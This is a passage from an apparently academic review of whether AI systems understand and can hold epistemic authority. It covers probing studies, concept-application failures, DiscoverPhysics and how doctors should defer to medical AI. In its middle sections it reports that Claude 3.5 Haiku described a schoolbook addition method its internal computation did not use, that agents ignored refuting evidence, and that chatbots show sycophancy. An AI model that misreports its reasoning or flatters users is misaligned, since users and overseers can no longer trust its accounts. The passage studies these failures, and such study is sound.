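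They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so it did not depend on distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

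A physics student would pass this test because she has learned Newton's law of gravitation from a book. Kepler would have failed it because he didn't know the law, but he surely understood something about orbits. He worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well. The network's failure shows that it lacked one particular explanation, but it may still have learned a good deal about the shapes of orbits.

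Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test included no physicists, who might have spotted the pattern by plotting the ten values against distance in a spreadsheet.

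Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than the codes for distant ones. The network only partly learned which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance.

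Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks robust to small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well.

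The second result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short interval Δ*t*, Newton's law implies that a planet at position **r** moves approximately like this, where *M* is the mass of the sun:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − (*GM* **r**(*t*) / |**r**(*t*)|³) Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network given only two positions must calculate something like the last term to predict well. So Liu and colleagues obtained a Newtonian network largely by removing the information it would have needed to fit an ellipse.

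The network with 100 positions also predicted better, because noise has less effect on a curve fitted to many points. In this experiment, training for accuracy alone favoured Kepler's solution over Newton's. Newton's would be more useful for answering what-if questions, such as how the planet would move if the sun were twice as heavy. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the law to handle situations very different from its training. Finding the force in a network's activity doesn't show that the network could use it to answer a new question.

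### Board positions inside a network

Networks trained on Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over their opponent's, provide stronger evidence of internal structure. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a small program, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the network's activity, and it was usually right. When the researchers altered the activity to match a different board position, the network tended to predict moves that were legal in that position. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler probe worked if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black or white.

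These results are good evidence of structural know-how. The network had learned to keep track of a board that nobody had shown it, and changing its internal representation of the board changed its moves, so it was using that representation to choose them.

Vafa and colleagues asked whether such networks would also rely on the board when they learned something new. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples and looked at the labels it gave to other lists. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. The two scores were based on these quantities:

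respecting the board = P(same label | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

The researchers rescaled the two scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures the training hadn't helped. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the result was often wrong in places but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Training to predict the next move seems to have preserved mainly the information that the next move depends on.

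In the same experiments, the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to answer questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. The one trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. So it had learned something that transferred, although the two scores above didn't show it. A human player could easily answer such questions by replaying the moves on a real board, but most people would find it hard to do from a list of moves, as the network had to.

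### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Language models can explain things in words, so researchers can test them more as they would a student. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake.

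An interpretation of a concept sorts every example into valid or invalid. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as a smallest set of examples such that any *human* interpretation that sorts all of them correctly must also sort every other example correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it sorts the whole keystone correctly but gets some other examples wrong.

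"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to decide whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing.) When they had to produce or edit an example, they failed 40% of the tasks of each kind. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't.

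In a further test, models produced examples and later judged whether those examples were correct. Their consistency varied widely, even among models of that time. On a scale where 0 is complete consistency and 1 is equivalent to guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, which had been trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03.

People might not pass the test, although the definition of a keystone implies that they would. Mancoridis and colleagues support the comparison with examples of mistakes that competent people wouldn't make, not with scores from people who took the same test. Some of the psychology questions also involved judging whether a post from an online forum showed a particular bias, and experts might disagree about the answers.

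People also sometimes give explanations they can't apply, like the medical student who had only memorised a definition. For someone like him, a correct definition isn't enough to show understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address this kind of objection by also requiring correct answers to some of the classification questions, but found that this only modestly improved the models' performance on further questions.

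*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), whose title reverses Dennett's phrase, argues more generally that language models can explain principles, including those of arithmetic and logic, that they can't reliably carry out. It attributes this to the way they represent symbols and learn procedures. If the limit is structural, later models with the same structure should share it. The claim is therefore testable, but failures in one generation of models can't establish it.

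### Successful actions and wrong explanations

A model can also do the right thing and give the wrong reason. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, looked for both this failure and its reverse. He tested Claude Opus 4.5 between December 2025 and January 2026, using GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model received measurements, proposed an explanation of what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

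In one task, the model had to make ten small programs run faster by giving hints to the compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements, which gave a rough idea of what the processor was doing. For one program, it predicted that a change would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. The model was much like Susie, who always succeeds in annoying John but is wrong about what annoys him.

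The other task was to adjust the training of a small image classifier, where the measurements directly showed how the training was going. This time 90% of the explanations matched, but only 60% of the changes helped. In one round, the model correctly identified which earlier change had made the training unstable, but its fix raised the classifier's error score from 0.77 to 1.17.

The study is good evidence that success and correct explanation don't always occur together in a fairly recent model, but it can't show how often one occurs without the other. The tasks differed in many ways besides the quality of the measurements. The successes could be tiny, and in the cache example the largest gain in speed was 1.3%. An explanation passed the test if a measurement moved as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. When Chacón Sartori varied how many past rounds the model could use in the compiler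 task, the average success rate was at best 33.3%, far below the 72% in the main result.

He argues that understanding also requires acting *because of* a correct explanation, and that the two failures show this connection is missing. Comparing success rates can't establish that, because a doctor may act on a correct diagnosis and still choose a drug that doesn't work. To find out whether an explanation guides an action, researchers would have to change the explanation and see whether the action changed too. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude.

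Chacón Sartori didn't give the tasks to human programmers, who may also misjudge why a hint makes a program faster. But an expert would probably drop the cache explanation after seeing that the rate of cache misses hadn't changed. The rate of mismatches between explanation and success fell from 50% to 20% in versions of the models that reasoned for longer, but these versions were no better at speeding up the programs.

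### How a model adds and how it describes adding

Chacón Sartori could compare the model's explanations with measurements of the programs, but checking what a model reports about its own reasoning requires looking inside the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated that the sum was about 92, and another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

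This explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95 is correct, and a pupil who gave it would get full marks, but it is false as a report of how the model reached 95. The model presumably learned to describe addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add in a single step because training rewarded correct answers. Nothing in that process would have required its description to match its method.

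A model's account of its own reasoning may show what it has learned about a subject without showing how it reached its answer. But some self-reports are accurate. Claude models, for example, could usually name the concepts that Gurnee and colleagues had planted in them. Researchers therefore have to check each kind of self-report separately.

Human experts would often fail the same test if asked to report how they reached an answer. As Chacón Sartori points out, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that ordinary people give plausible reasons for their choices that don't match how they made them. Someone who adds on paper can describe her method accurately because the steps are in front of her, but most thinking leaves no such record. If understanding required accurate reports, people would understand much less than we suppose.

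### Physics that no textbook describes

Most of these tests of language models covered subjects that people have written about at length, so a model might remember an explanation without being able to work one out. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion to try to prevent this. In one world, the force between particles regularly reverses direction. Others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension.

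The model explores a world by placing test particles, choosing their starting speeds and observing where they go. After several rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how new particles will move. To pass, the program's average squared error must be less than a tenth of the variation in the particles' paths, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation against criteria written by people. The test therefore covers both explanation and transfer to new cases, and the model can learn about the world only through experiments it chooses itself.

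Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt at each and half of them with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, respectively. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed only 0.9% with one attempt, which shows how quickly results about language models can become outdated. The researchers used default settings and think more reasoning time might raise the scores of both leading models.

GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Opus 4.7, with an average error of 0.002 compared with 0.01, but its explanations scored slightly lower, at 0.59 compared with 0.61. The difference in explanation scores is too small to mean much, especially as the judge came from the same family as Opus 4.7. The effect of extra experiments is more informative. GPT-5.5's explanations didn't improve significantly after four rounds, although its predictions kept getting better, while Opus 4.7 improved on both as the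 number of rounds rose to 16. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on one kind of law early and then refine its numbers. This problem is similar to the one with the orbits but milder, since GPT-5.5 could still explain many of the worlds.

Opus 4.7 also showed some evidence of noticing when a method doesn't apply. When the researchers added heavy noise to the measurements in one world, it recognised the problem, designed experiments that reduced the noise's effect, and still gave good explanations. But Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues in which AI agents working on scientific tasks ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded attempts and revised a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26%. These lapses occurred even when the final answer was correct.

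Wiemann and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with physicists, and an expert might well miss a hidden dimension after a few rounds of noisy data. Some of the failures look more basic. In one failed attempt at the world where the force changes over time, the model hadn't measured the particles at enough different times to reveal the change, though a careful experimenter would probably have done so.

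## Expertise and epistemic authority

A patient usually can't check what a radiologist tells her about a scan. She believes it because the radiologist is far more likely than she is to be right. If a program is more likely to be right than the radiologist, the radiologist seems to have the same reason to believe the program. Some philosophers accept this and say that such a program has epistemic authority over the radiologist. Others think that epistemic authority requires understanding the subject or taking part in medicine as a scientific practice.

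### Experts, authorities and preemption

On Alvin Goldman's account, an expert knows a field better than most other people in the community do. Epistemic authority is relative to a person. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, on which someone is an authority for another person, in a field and at a time, if she is much better placed than that person to reach the truth or some similar goal, is able and willing to help, and the person correctly believes this. A medical student may therefore be an authority for her grandfather on what his blood test measures without being an expert. A leading radiologist is an expert, but she isn't an authority for an equally good colleague.

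Authority can also be narrower in scope than expertise, as *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* describes. A patient who has correctly identified an expert in breast imaging may still not know whether that expert has authority on a particular question about implants.

Preemption means letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons, not merely adding it to them. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, arguing that people sometimes do what they should more reliably by following a command than by weighing the reasons themselves. Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in 2012. Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, describes how this can feel to a patient. He had a spreading rash and suspected his new foam mattress. His dermatologist told him to "forget about the mattress," and he stopped counting his suspicion as a reason at all, rather than weighing it against the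 doctor's opinion and finding it weaker.

The main case for preemption is the track-record argument. If the dermatologist is right about rashes more often than the patient, he relies on the less reliable judgment whenever he follows his own view against hers. Even if he gives her opinion great weight, his confidence will differ from hers, and Zagzebski thinks this takes him further from the truth. Zagzebski's defenders add that the dermatologist has presumably considered the mattress already, so a patient who adds it to her verdict counts the same evidence twice.

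Critics reply that authorities often lack evidence that the other person has. Jäger also points out that people want more from an authority than true beliefs. A patient who believes he has eczema only because the doctor says so, and can't connect this with anything else he knows, is far from understanding his rash. Preemption also seems to leave people defenceless when an expert says something absurd. *Preemptive Authority* discusses Jennifer Lackey's alternative, a total evidence view on which a layperson weighs the expert's word together with her other reasons, and so can reject an obviously false judgement. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a limited version of preemption, on which disagreeing with an authority is rational only in a narrow range of cases.

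Popowicz keeps preemption but changes what it applies to. On his view, an authority tells people what counts as a good reason, what state the evidence is in and how to approach the question. The dermatologist's remark about the mattress was an instruction of this kind. The patient could still think about his rash for himself, with guidance on which ideas were worth considering.

### Understanding as a condition of expertise

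Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that doctors would have an obligation to defer to AI systems that outperform them. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that such systems can even be experts. With the account of understanding that Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, attribute to them, their argument is:

1. An epistemic expert must understand the field.
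2. Understanding requires the ability to recognise that something is true, to appreciate the significance of its truth, and to act on it.
3. AI systems lack these abilities.
4. So AI systems are not epistemic experts.

Premise 1 comes from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the knower's intellectual abilities and character. The premise also fits how people ordinarily talk. The pigeons that sorted tissue images were not experts on breast cancer, and greater accuracy would not have made them experts.

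Premises 2 and 3 are the problem. Recognising that something is true might only mean telling true claims from false ones, which a good classifier does within its range. If it instead means caring about the truth, as a conscientious scientist does, premise 2 is too strict, because a bored radiologist who cares only about getting home can still understand a scan. Premise 3 is easy to accept for the mammogram system, which does nothing with its score, but harder to accept for an AI agent that changes its plan when it finds the flights full. None of the three abilities is defined in terms of experience, so the argument gives no reason to think that a machine would have to be conscious to become an expert. Someone who holds that grasping is itself an experience could add that reason, but would then have to defend the phenomenal view of understanding.

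The conclusion also allows for authority without expertise. *Experts or Authorities?*, an earlier working paper with the same title as the published article, suggested that future AI systems might have a form of epistemic authority because of developments in large language models. *New Publication*, the article's announcement by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, grants AI only weak authority in certain contexts.

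Ferrario and colleagues prefer to attribute full authority to a person and a machine together. They rely on the theory of distributed cognition, which treats some thinking as spread across people and their tools. They argue that when a doctor successfully makes an AI system part of her own work, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. This is a sensible account of the patient's position, since the patient hears one verdict from a doctor who has used the software. It helps the doctor less, because when her reading differs from the software's, she has to decide which to follow and can't defer to a hybrid that includes her.

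### Authority through a practice

For Popowicz, a doctor has authority because she has the skills and know-how to take part in a good method of inquiry, has access to the evidence it needs, and can tell the patient how to think about the question. The patient lacks these skills, values what he can learn from the method, and recognises that the doctor has mastered it. On this account, authority is based on know-how, so whether a machine could have authority would depend partly on whether a learned, flexible capacity is know-how.

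Kerasidou and Kerasidou use this account to argue against authority for medical AI, and for machine learning in particular:

1. Authority in medicine comes from the scientific method that underlies medical practice.
2. That method seeks causes as well as accurate correlations.
3. Machine learning finds correlations in a particular body of data and can't check them against anything outside it.
4. So, as long as medicine seeks causes, medical AI has no authority in it.

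They conclude that doctors should treat AI as another useful tool, like the stethoscope or the X-ray machine.

Alex London had already questioned premise 2. He pointed out that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works, and concluded that much of medicine is as opaque as a neural network. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine tries to close such gaps in knowledge rather than merely accept them, for example through randomised controlled trials.

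But a randomised trial doesn't close this kind of gap. If researchers give lithium to half the patients at random and the lithium group does better, they have good evidence that lithium causes the improvement but no explanation of how. They can test software the same way, to find out whether using it causes doctors to detect more cancers. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves report that evidence-based medicine ranks trials at the top of its hierarchy of evidence and reasoning about mechanisms near the bottom. Doctors want to know why things happen, but they often accept a well-tested answer before they have an explanation.

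Premise 3 is too sweeping for the AI systems of 2026. In the DiscoverPhysics tests, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out some unfamiliar laws of motion by running its own experiments, which is much closer to the traditional scientific method than sifting a fixed set of data. The premise is true of the mammogram system, but it matters less than it seems to, because finding a tumour on a scan depends mainly on a correlation between how tissue looks and what it is. Correlations can more easily mislead a program that recommends treatments. It might learn from hospital records that patients who receive a certain drug die more often, when the reason is that doctors give the drug to the sickest patients. The argument is therefore much stronger against programs that recommend treatments than against programs that read scans.

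Kerasidou and Kerasidou also cite Ramón Alvarado's view that the fact that something works is a pragmatic reason to accept it, not an epistemic one. This is right if "works" means it saves money or time. If it means its answers are usually true, it is hard to think of a better epistemic reason.

Popowicz's account supports the simpler objection that the mammogram system can't tell anyone what to count as a reason. It could never tell a patient to forget about the mattress, for example. A chatbot could, so on this account a chatbot comes closer to having authority than a much more accurate classifier. Whether the patient should listen would depend on how good the chatbot's advice about reasons was, which is harder to test than the accuracy of a diagnosis.

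### Whether tested reliability is enough

London thinks accurate results matter more than being able to explain how a system produces them. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar position on black-box algorithms in 2021. In a summary of their paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that no person or group can examine such algorithms closely enough to determine their inner states. According to Lange, Durán and Jongsma argue that trust in medical AI depends on how reliable its outputs are and doesn't necessarily require transparency. Eryol (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* that they attach conditions, including validation and oversight.

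Rico Hauswald revises the concept of authority so that AI systems can have it. According to Bell's (2026) master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald observes that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or don't testify, and concludes that neither is essential. Lange agrees, and rejects definitions that require beliefs because he finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities. This is rather hasty. Someone who thinks that only believers can be authorities will agree that people rely on the software, but will call it an excellent instrument rather than an authority.

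*Black-box assisted medical decisions* objects that doctors owe their patients more than reliability. Proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, which a doctor who simply passes on a black box's output can't do. The objection is a good one, but it concerns how to treat patients rather than what to believe. A doctor may be right to believe the output even if it would be wrong to operate before she can explain the recommendation to the patient.

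The philosopher Duede argues that neither deep learning's record in science nor a particular model's record on new data can, by itself, justify believing that the model is reliable. This seems too demanding if taken strictly, since lithium's results alone gave doctors good reason to rely on it. But a record supports conclusions only about cases like those in the record. Someone who knows how a thermometer works can tell that it will be accurate in a bath and useless in a furnace. Without similar knowledge of what a network responds to, people may be unable to tell which new scans are relevantly like the old ones.

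Developers may also update the network after release, for instance because new data no longer resemble the training data. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that users often can't tell what an update has changed, a problem he calls update opacity. The network's impressive record may then come from a version that the hospital no longer uses.

### Right only by luck

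Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that even good evidence that an AI system is reliable may not give a doctor knowledge. In their example, an opaque system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor believes the prediction, it is true, and he has evidence that the system is reliable, but they still deny that he has knowledge.

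Their argument uses a safety condition, which says roughly that people know something only if they couldn't easily have been wrong about it. A man who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. Schmidt and colleagues propose a version, Safety*, that takes the doctor's own perspective into account:

1. The doctor knows that the prediction is true only if, relative to his perspective, his belief couldn't easily have been false.
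2. AI systems sometimes malfunction, and he can neither see how this one works nor check its output.
3. A great deal depends on whether the prediction is right.
4. In these circumstances, his belief could easily have been false relative to his perspective, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.
5. So he doesn't know that the prediction is true.

The condition refers to the doctor's perspective because a working system and a broken one look the same to him, even if the system is in fact working well and he couldn't easily have been wrong. But then the argument may also rule out knowledge that doctors seem to have. They seem to learn a great deal from blood counts, though they can't check a count by looking at the blood and most couldn't explain how the counting machine works. A defender could answer that laboratories test their machines with samples whose results they already know,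 and that technicians are familiar with the ways the machines fail. But hospitals could test AI systems with known cases too. The problem would then be a lack of checks, to which opacity contributes, rather than opacity itself.

Another objection is that if the doctor knows the system is nearly always right, it is odd to call him lucky when it is right again. The usual reply compares him with someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million. She has overwhelming evidence that she will lose, but many philosophers deny that she *knows* it before the draw. The comparison shows that a high probability may not be enough for knowledge, but it also suggests that people can act reasonably without knowledge. The ticket-holder would be foolish to quit her job in the hope of winning, and the doctor might be foolish to ignore the system's prediction.

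Premise 3 has a strange consequence. If the high stakes are essential, another doctor with the same evidence could know the same thing as long as little depended on it. Some philosophers accept that knowledge depends on the stakes in this way, while others think the stakes only affect how much evidence someone needs before acting.

The argument does not depend on whether the system is conscious. The doctor would be in the same position with a brilliant colleague who announced risks without explaining them and whose judgement sometimes failed without warning.

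### Testimony or an instrument reading

A doctor can come to know that a patient has a tumour by believing a colleague who knows it and says so. On the simplest view of testimony, knowledge passes from speaker to hearer, so the speaker must already have it, though some philosophers think that testimony can also generate new knowledge. If software outputs were testimony in this simple sense, the doctor could gain knowledge from a mammogram score only if the software already had that knowledge. She would then have to settle whether competence without consciousness is knowledge before she could learn anything from the score.

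Bell points out that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and that current AI systems probably have no such intentions. The mammogram system doesn't seem to be trying to tell anyone something when it marks a region of a scan.

An instrument reading works differently, because the instrument needn't know anything. Smithies's blindsight patient could treat her own guesses this way, and the doctor can do the same with a flag from the software:

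1. The software has flagged this breast.
2. Of the breasts that it flags in a screening programme like this one, about 3 in 100 have cancer.
3. So the chance that this breast has cancer is about 3%.

The figure in step 2 comes from the earlier calculation for 1,000 breasts. All the knowledge here belongs to the doctor, who infers it from the output and the system's record. Reasoning this way also protects her from becoming far too confident, as she might if she took the flag as an expert's statement that the breast has cancer and remembered that the expert finds nearly nine cancers in ten.

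For a system with one task and a long record, the instrument view is clearly better. It explains how the doctor can learn from the output without deciding whether the system has beliefs, meanings or experiences. Its weakness is that step 2 needs a record of similar cases, and it is hard to say which cases are similar.

Philosophers of science disagree about how far AI systems can be compared to instruments. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the idea that scientists who can't check each other's work have to trust each other, and that trust makes sense only between agents who can be held accountable. AI systems are not such agents, so scientists who depend on opaque ones seem to have nobody suitable to trust. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that relying on an opaque system doesn't require trust. It gives the example of AlphaFold2, whose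 predictions of protein shapes biologists can compare with laboratory measurements. *Living with Uncertainty* argues that developers can be responsible for what their opaque systems do, and that research done entirely by people also leaves some uncertainty.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to Boisseau's criticism of the comparison between AI and human experts. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

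Chatbots are the best candidates for this mixed category. A language model produces sentences, offers reasons and answers follow-up questions. If Cappelen and Dever are right that it has intentions, it may testify in the full sense. It is also hard to read as an instrument, because people ask it about almost anything in almost any wording, and its record on one kind of question may reveal little about its reliability on another.

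Bell proposes modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. Someone who faces two chatbots that disagree about a drug can ask how a layperson should choose between two doctors who disagree, and then look for differences that would change the answer. One important difference is that two doctors who examine a patient separately and agree support each other's judgment, whereas two chatbots that learned from much the same text may share the same mistake. Bell also mentions sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them. A doctor who tells a chatbot what she suspects gains less from its agreement than she would from a frank colleague's.

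### When to defer and when to override

An invented example shows how far a doctor can rely on an AI's good record. A hospital has 1,000 scans, each with a right answer of yes or no. Of these, 950 are ordinary, and the AI gets 96% of them right and the doctor 90%. The other 50 are unusual, perhaps because the patients have had surgery, and the AI gets 40% of them right and the doctor 80%.

| Policy | Correct on 950 ordinary scans | Correct on 50 unusual scans | Total correct |
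|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer to the AI | 912 | 20 | 932 |
| Never defer | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Defer except on unusual scans | 912 | 40 | 952 |

If the doctor can't tell the two kinds of scan apart, the track-record argument is right and she should always defer. Disagreeing with the AI isn't enough to justify overriding it. If she and the AI make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 153 scans, and the AI will be right on 95 of those.

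The doctor does better still if she can recognise the unusual scans, and she needn't be certain. Let *p* be the chance that the scan in front of her is unusual. Overriding the AI pays when her chance of being right is greater than its chance:

0.80*p* + 0.90(1 − *p*) > 0.40*p* + 0.96(1 − *p*)

0.40*p* > 0.06(1 − *p*)

*p* > 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13

So she should override once the chance that a scan is unusual exceeds about 13%. The threshold is low because overriding costs little on an ordinary scan and gains a lot on an unusual one. (The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a hospital that feared missed cancers more than false alarms would have to weight them differently.)

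The same threshold applies to whole hospitals. At a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 scans were unusual, a doctor who always deferred to the software would get 848 right, and one who never deferred would get 880. The software would therefore have no authority over the doctor there, even though it had not changed.

A doctor who is bad at recognising unusual scans can do worse by overriding the AI than by always deferring to it. Suppose she picks out 40 of the 50 unusual scans but also mistakes 95 ordinary ones for unusual. She overrides the AI on all 135 and gets about 942 right overall, which is still better than always deferring. If she instead mistakes 380 ordinary scans for unusual, her total falls to about 925, which is worse than always deferring.

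Lange's total evidence view gives rules for this. A user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of these circumstances:

- The question lies outside the range for which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer. The rule about range covers the unusual scans, and the rule about unconsidered reasons covers an operation the software has no record of. The rule about disagreement needs more care, because if the doctor's 90% accuracy is close enough to the AI's 96% for her to count as comparably reliable, she should reconsider whenever they disagree about an ordinary scan, even though the AI is right in about 73% of those disagreements.

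Lange presents his view as an alternative to preemption, but a preemptionist could accept the policy that gives 952. She would say that the AI has authority over the doctor only on ordinary scans, and that the doctor should let its verdict replace her own on those scans. The two views differ on what the doctor should do with her own reading of an ordinary scan. Under strict preemption, she should ignore it. Yet if the doctor's mistakes are independent of the AI's, the AI is right on 99.5% of the ordinary scans where she agrees with it, compared with 73% of those where she doesn't. She should still accept the AI's verdict, but her own reading should affect how confident she is in it, and therefore whether she orders another test.

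This is a good reason to prefer the total evidence view, and it answers Zagzebski's claim that having a different degree of confidence from the authority takes one further from the truth. The benefit depends on the doctor reading the image independently. If the same features of the image mislead both her and the AI, or if she looks at its answer first, her agreement is weaker evidence. Eryol recommends that vets list the possible diagnoses before consulting an AI system, which would help keep their judgement independent.

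A system therefore deserves deference only on the kinds of cases it handles reliably, and someone or something has to recognise when a case falls outside them. Recognising this is one sign of understanding, but software that reads medical scans needn't do it itself. A radiologist can ask about past operations, an automatic check can reject unfamiliar images, and a hospital can test the software on its own patients before using it. None of these checks requires the software to be conscious, and the automatic check doesn't require a conscious checker either. Each check also needs a track record, since one that raises too many false alarms does more harm than good.

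Lange argues that AI makes the limits of authority easier to miss. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, but software gives no such signs, and its users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. This overstates the difference, because engineers can make a system report its uncertainty or decline to answer, although the mammogram system's score for a surgical scar looks like any other.

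Doctors may also lose the skill that makes their overrides worthwhile. Lange calls this expertise atrophy, and hopes that doctors who have to keep looking for reasons to override the AI will stay in practice. Suppose the doctor in the example, after years of deferring, is right on only 70% of ordinary scans and 50% of unusual ones. She would then have to be about 72% sure that a scan was unusual before overriding the AI. Even if she recognised every unusual scan, she would add only 5 correct answers to the AI's total, down from 20.

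## AI advice in medicine and law

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have set rules on how far doctors and courts may rely on AI, although philosophers have not settled whether it knows anything. These rules mostly leave decisions to a person, who is supposed to be able to check the AI's advice. Researchers have tested how well people do this, with mixed results.

### Software that doctors can check

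In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains which software qualifies. It must:

- work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines
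- not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors
- support or make recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease
- enable that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The mammogram system doesn't qualify, because it analyses images. Another program might look up a woman's family history, her past mammogram results and whether she carries a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast cancer. That program can qualify if it only suggests that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms.

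In effect, Congress lets a doctor's ability to check software's advice take the place of FDA oversight. A system that no doctor can check may still reach hospitals, but its developer has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include getting clearance or approval before selling it.

To make review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it, and how well it performed in clinical studies and on which patients. The software should flag anything missing from the patient's record. For example, a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure could show how the patient's details match the criteria in published guidelines, so that a doctor could check each match.

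The guidance also allows for machine learning, but it is less clear what a doctor would be reviewing then. She could read that a neural network was right for 90% of similar patients. That would give her a good reason to rely on the network, but she still wouldn't know why it recommended this drug for this patient. The FDA says that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient will help. However, the agency's recommendations aren't binding, and developers may satisfy the law in another way.

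A doctor also needs time to check the advice, so the FDA refuses the exemption to software for urgent, critical decisions. It doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it does intend to if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, because a doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act when nothing prompts her to. The only research the FDA cites on this is a conference paper from 2004, although researchers have since tested the problem directly on doctors.

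### Human oversight in the European Union

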